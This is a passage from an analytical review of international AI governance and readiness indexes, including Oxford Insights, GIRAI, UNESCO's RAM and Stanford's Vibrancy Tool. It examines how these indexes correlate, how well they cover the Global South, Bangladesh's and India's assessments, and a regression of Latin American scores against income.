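The correlation of −0.44 with the Vibrancy Tool is also doubtful. It rests on at most 36 countries, the number that Stanford's tool covers, so even if the calculation is right, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.67 to −0.13. Both comparisons in his appendix between parts of GIRAI and parts of the Vibrancy Tool are positive. The correlation for the five countries with full scores is also positive, at 0.21. A mistake in matching the countries could produce a figure like −0.44, though nothing in the paper shows that he made one.

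It is still plausible that the two have little to do with each other, as some of his rankings show.

| Country | Oxford index (183 countries) | GIRAI 2024 (138 countries) | Vibrancy Tool 2024 (36 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Estonia | 21 | 6 | 32 |
| China | 23 | 32 | 2 |
| India | 45 | 25 | 4 |

China and India have a great deal of AI activity but scored poorly on protecting people from its harms. Estonia is too small to have much AI activity, but its rules and institutions are strong. Stanford HAI and the Global Center on AI Governance could therefore both be right about these countries.

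AGILE is the outlier on governance. Its three governance measures correlate with Oxford's governance and ethics scores at 0.02, 0.15 and 0.16, and one of the three correlates negatively with GIRAI's governance scores. AGILE is a better starting point than GIRAI for understanding why experts disagree about AI governance.

Levy Yeyati also argues that the indexes disagree even when they measure similar things, since measures of innovation and research in six of them have an average correlation of only 0.58. That is a fair point, but the measures are less similar than their names suggest. The lowest correlation, 0.02, is between Stanford's research and development score and an IMF score that combines innovation with economic integration.

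His averages also mix pairs of indexes that cover well over 100 countries with pairs that cover 40 or fewer, and he warns that such correlations are not directly comparable. Almost any two measures that improve with national income will correlate strongly in a sample that runs from Chad to Singapore, but they might not among 36 countries that all have a substantial AI industry. So part of the difference between 0.93 and −0.44 comes from the choice of countries.

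The data are also old. His GIRAI scores are from 2024. He dates his Oxford scores to 2023, but they rank China 23rd, its place in the 2024 edition, so he may have used that one. Both editions came out before Oxford Insights changed its question.

His results don't help compare UNESCO with the OECD. Going Digital measures digital development in general and covers little AI policy. The OECD.AI Index would have been the right measure, but it came out three months after his paper. UNESCO also gives countries no RAM scores to correlate with the OECD's.

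### The United States in two rankings

The United States came first in the 2025 Oxford index. In the 2026 edition of GIRAI, it ranks behind both Brazil and Chile.

The two results are compatible if they measure different things. Iida and colleagues attribute the United States' lead to its private companies, research institutions and computing power. These help a government that wants to use AI for the public's benefit, which is what Oxford Insights set out to measure, but they don't by themselves help someone whom an algorithm has treated unfairly. Brazil and Chile have much smaller AI industries, but Levy Yeyati notes that both have invested in ethical and rights-based frameworks, which earn little credit in rankings that reward commercial success.

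American policy has also changed. The United States ranked fifth in the 2024 edition of GIRAI and tied with Canada for the highest scores on action against bias. In early 2025, within the period covered by the 2026 edition, the new administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. This may have lowered the US score, and so may GIRAI's new way of recording whether governments carry out their frameworks.

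Differences in what the trackers measure can't explain every disagreement. If one tracker records a data protection law in a country and another records none for the same date, one of them is wrong. Overall scores are harder to judge because they combine many measures. A fairer test for the United States would compare its GIRAI result with its score on the Oxford index's governance pillar alone. If it also ranked first in the world on that pillar, it would be much harder to explain the gap between the two rankings by a difference in what they measure.

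## How well the trackers cover the Global South

Oxford Insights scored 195 countries in its 2025 index, more than any other tracker, so it covers the Global South best by number of countries. But a country can have a score even if nobody who lives there gathered the evidence or helped decide what the index measures.

| Tracker | Countries | Who gathers the evidence | Who decides what to measure |
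|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | Over 70 using it (2025) | A consultant and team in the country | UNESCO, from a text that its member states adopted |
| Oxford index (2025) | 195 | Researchers for Oxford Insights | Oxford Insights |
| GIRAI (2026) | 135, including 39 in Africa | One local expert per country | A South African think tank, after consulting regional experts |
| OECD policy database (2026) | More than 80 jurisdictions and organisations | Mostly national contact points | OECD |
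| OECD.AI Index (2026) | OECD members only | OECD staff | OECD, with member governments and an expert group |
| Vibrancy Tool (2024) | 36 | Stanford HAI, from public data | Stanford HAI and its expert panel |

The figure for the policy database counts organisations as well as countries. The database can include governments outside the OECD, and it includes Cambodia's. The OECD's members include Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico but no African country, so the OECD.AI Index has no data on Africa.

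Levy Yeyati writes that none of the 36 countries in the Vibrancy Tool is Latin American. He is probably mistaken, because he also estimates how much Latin American countries differ from others on that tool, which requires data on at least one of them. Either way, a tool with 36 countries leaves out most of the Global South.

GIRAI has shrunk slightly since its first edition. That edition covered 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa, according to Paris Peace Forum's *The largest study on responsible AI is out* (2024). LIRNEasia, a Sri Lankan think tank, supervised researchers in 15 of the countries, approving or rejecting their questionnaires before passing them to reviewers, according to its *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). For the 2026 edition, the Global Center on AI Governance recruited through an open call that drew over 1,000 applicants. It also revised its framework after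 consulting regional experts, so people in the South had some influence on the questions as well as the answers.

### How many countries have a RAM report

Announcements about the RAM often use "launch" for both the start of an assessment and the release of the finished report. In May 2026, AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reported that an assessment was beginning. Three months earlier, UNESCO (2026) had announced a launch in India to mark the release of the finished report.

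The totals are no clearer, and none of them is a count of finished assessments. In 2023, 50 countries were "engaged" in the RAM, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* (2023). The list included India, whose report took until February 2026. *Bangladesh's AI Moment* (Wasif, 2026) puts the total at over 60, and UNESCO's own figure from 2025 is over 70.

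At least nine countries have a finished report: Bangladesh, Brazil, Cambodia, Chile, El Salvador, India, the Maldives, Morocco and Senegal. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* covers El Salvador's report. The total is probably higher, because indicelatam.cl expected reports from Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba within months. Laos also began its assessment in January 2025 and later announced an event to release the report, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Lao PDR to unveil UNESCO AI Ethics Readiness Assessment report*.

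The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has its own series of national studies, the AI Landscape Assessments. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) counts 26 completed by July 2026 and 10 more under way. These assessments don't belong in the RAM total, though they are easy to confuse with RAM reports, especially since UNDP also worked on the RAM report for Bangladesh.

### Bangladesh and India

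Wasif reports that Bangladesh ranks 75th in the Oxford index but doesn't name the edition. The country's RAM report, which the government presented with UNESCO and UNDP in November 2025, provides information that such a rank omits.

The assessors found unstable internet and electricity outside Dhaka, little high-performance computing, and a shortage of specialists in data protection, cybersecurity and AI, according to BSS's *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled* (2025). Adhikari, Tamang and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the report in *AI Governance and Readiness in Education and the Sustainable Development Goal 4*. In rural areas, 29.7% of people use the internet, compared with 66.8% in urban areas. Over 75% of secondary schools have computers, but only 53% have internet access. A ministry that wanted to put AI tutors in schools would need these details, which a rank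 does not provide.

Other findings are hard to quantify. Jahangir writes in *How ready is Bangladesh for the era of AI?* that the assessors found institutions had barely changed how they work after repeated leaks of identity, health and education data. He also cites the report's finding that Bangladesh has failed to build open datasets in Bangla at scale. Wasif adds that AI ethics teaching is "nearly absent" and that the report lists 15 priority actions.

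The two Bangladeshi accounts differ on public trust. BSS, the national news agency, reports high public confidence in the government's digital services, while Jahangir says the report signals declining trust. Both could be right if trust is high but falling. BSS was covering an official launch and Jahangir was writing an opinion piece, which may explain why they chose different findings. Jahangir is not a complete outsider, since he belongs to a UNESCO network of AI ethics experts. He also co-wrote *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (Sultana, Samad and colleagues, 2026), which argues that readiness in the Global South depends on curriculum design as well as infrastructure.

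Governments may not act on a detailed diagnosis. Wasif found it unclear how the government's draft AI policy for 2026–2030 relates to the RAM recommendations, and almost nothing came of the strategy an earlier government drafted in 2019–2020.

Few of the other trackers would help a reader studying Bangladesh. The OECD.AI Index leaves it out because it is not an OECD member. GIRAI may also have left it out in 2024, since Bangladesh is not on Levy Yeyati's list of countries that GIRAI, Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) all scored.

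UNESCO produced India's RAM report with the government's IndiaAI Mission and the law firm Ikigai Law. Adhikari and colleagues conclude that India is ahead of Bangladesh, Bhutan and the Maldives on AI in education. They also report a shortage of qualified AI teachers and unequal access outside the major cities. India's fourth place in the 2024 Vibrancy Tool does not measure how widely people share in the country's AI activity.

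### The gap between North and South

Countries in the Global South scored 27 out of 100 on average in the 2026 edition of GIRAI, and countries in the Global North scored 55. The overall average was about 35, so roughly 95 of the 135 countries in the index must be in the South. Africa had the lowest regional average, 22. Only six of the 39 African countries in the index (Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco) scored above the overall average.

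The Global Center on AI Governance also reports that national frameworks in the South now cover 4.7 of its topics on average, up from 2.5 in the first edition. In the North, the average rose from 8.2 to 11.1. The gap therefore grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4, even though the South had the larger percentage increase (88%, compared with 35% in the North). Some of the change may come from the Center's revision of its framework.

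The Center classes 78% of the South's frameworks as non-binding, compared with 42% in the North. It found evidence of implementation for 45% of active frameworks in the South, compared with 55% worldwide. African governments have implemented about 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills but only about 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. This may be because training programmes are popular, while ethical rules can restrict what a government can do.

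Scores vary widely within the Global South. Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay scored higher than the United States. Kyrgyzstan, with 51.64, scored higher than South Korea and Singapore.

*Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, counts policies instead of scoring countries. Its database covers 734 laws, strategies, guidelines and voluntary commitments from 2011 to 2024. The institute attributes 516 of them to the North and 183 to the South. The South's share of each year's new initiatives rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024. The institute includes China, India and Singapore in the South. Those three countries account for 76 of the 183 initiatives, and Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 15.

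The Igarapé Institute built its own database, but it took 47% of its cases, and 58% of its Southern cases, from OECD.AI. A government whose contact point submits little to the OECD is therefore likely to look inactive in Igarapé's count too. The institute also kept only those OECD.AI entries with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title, which would exclude any policy listed only under its Spanish or Portuguese name.

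To fill gaps, the institute's researchers also searched the web. Their searches produced 19% of the Southern cases but only 11% of the Northern ones, which suggests that existing databases miss more in the South. The researchers probably still missed some cases. The institute lists only five initiatives for Brazil, which seems too few for a country ranked 11th in GIRAI. Its table of countries by income group is unreliable, because it gives all upper-middle-income countries together three initiatives, when China alone has 27.

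### Are the indexes biased?

Levy Yeyati argues that much of Latin America's poor showing comes from the indexes' methods. He says their makers use what is easy to count, which favours countries with published strategies, English documents and registered patents over countries where people use AI in informal businesses or on cheap phones. He points to Uruguay, which gets only modest scores for its digital public services. He also cites Kenya's mobile money, but this is a weaker example because a payment service need not involve AI.

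To see how much of the gap is due to income, he fits this equation to each index:

score = a + b × log(income per person) + c × (1 for Latin America and the Caribbean, 0 for elsewhere)

Here c is the average difference between a Latin American country's score and the score of an equally rich country elsewhere.

| Index | b | c | p-value for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIRAI | 8.1 | −12.7 | 0.001 |
| AGILE | 3.2 | −10.0 | 0.024 |
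| Oxford index | 7.0 | −9.0 | 0.001 |
| IMF | 6.8 | −6.4 | 0.012 |
| Tortoise | 3.7 | −4.8 | 0.305 |
| Going Digital | 3.8 | −1.4 | 0.772 |
| Vibrancy Tool | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0.910 |

Latin American countries score much lower in the Oxford index and GIRAI than countries elsewhere with similar incomes. In the Oxford index, where a doubling of income goes with about 4.9 more points, a Latin American country scores about as well as a country elsewhere with 28% of its income. In GIRAI, it scores about as well as a country elsewhere with 21% of its income.

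The regression cannot show why the gap exists, because c would be negative in either of two cases: if Latin American governments had done less about AI than equally rich governments elsewhere, or if they had done just as much and the index makers had failed to find it.

Latin America's gap is larger in GIRAI than in the Oxford index, both in points and relative to income. This suggests that English is not the main problem, because GIRAI's local researchers could presumably read the national documents. Patents can't explain much of the gap either, since GIRAI is mostly about policy. GIRAI could still be biased in other ways, for example if a ministry uses AI carefully but has no written policy for a researcher to find. But a good part of the gap is probably a real lag.

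Some of the Latin American gap may also reflect a European advantage. Members of the European Union share rules on data protection, and now on AI, that a Latin American government has to write for itself. Latvia came 9th in the 2026 edition of GIRAI and Bulgaria 15th. If Levy Yeyati had allowed for EU membership as well as income, the gap might well have been smaller.

He also seems to have counted most countries twice in his comparison of regional averages. His sample for the Oxford index has 58 Latin American and Caribbean countries, but the region has only 33 independent states. His worldwide total for that index is 364, although he says elsewhere that it covers 183 countries. His totals for GIRAI (274 instead of 138) and AGILE (78 instead of 40) are also almost exactly double.

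Counting every country twice would not change the 9-point and 13-point gaps, but it would make them look more certain than they are. If the regressions used the duplicated data, the p-values for the Oxford index and GIRAI should be about 0.02 instead of 0.001, and the gap in AGILE would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Levy Yeyati accepts that biased measures "do not alter the fundamental picture" of a region falling behind. His scores predate GIRAI's second edition, in which the top five Latin American countries scored between 52 and 63, close to or above the Global North average.

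The bias toward published strategies can raise a Southern country's score as easily as lower it. Levy Yeyati mentions anecdotal evidence that Latin American governments with almost no budget for AI have published strategies in English to be more visible in indexes such as Oxford's. Nepal's 2025 AI policy sets a national goal of reaching the top 50 of the Oxford index, according to Adhikari and colleagues, though the country has not yet had an independent, scored readiness assessment.

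### Local depth and comparability

Levy Yeyati sees a trade-off in the RAM between local depth and comparability. Adhikari and colleagues encountered this when they compared the RAM reports on Bangladesh, India and the Maldives with a UNDP assessment of Bhutan. On teachers' readiness for AI, they reported that 12% of teachers in the Maldives have had AI training, but they used scores for the government as a whole for Bhutan instead and gave no figure for Bangladesh or India. They judged India to be the most advanced based on the scale of its national programmes, a standard that favours large countries.

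Levy Yeyati proposes an index with a common core for every country and optional modules, such as innovation or social resilience. Each government would choose and weight its modules after consulting companies and civil society. The index would be voluntary and not tied to development loans, to give governments less reason to chase a good result. The core would allow some comparison between countries, but the modules would be as hard to compare as RAM reports are now, and a government could still choose the ones on which it expected to do well.

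UNESCO could get some of that benefit for less money by asking every national team for the same twenty or so figures, from the same sources and years, and leaving the rest of the report to them.
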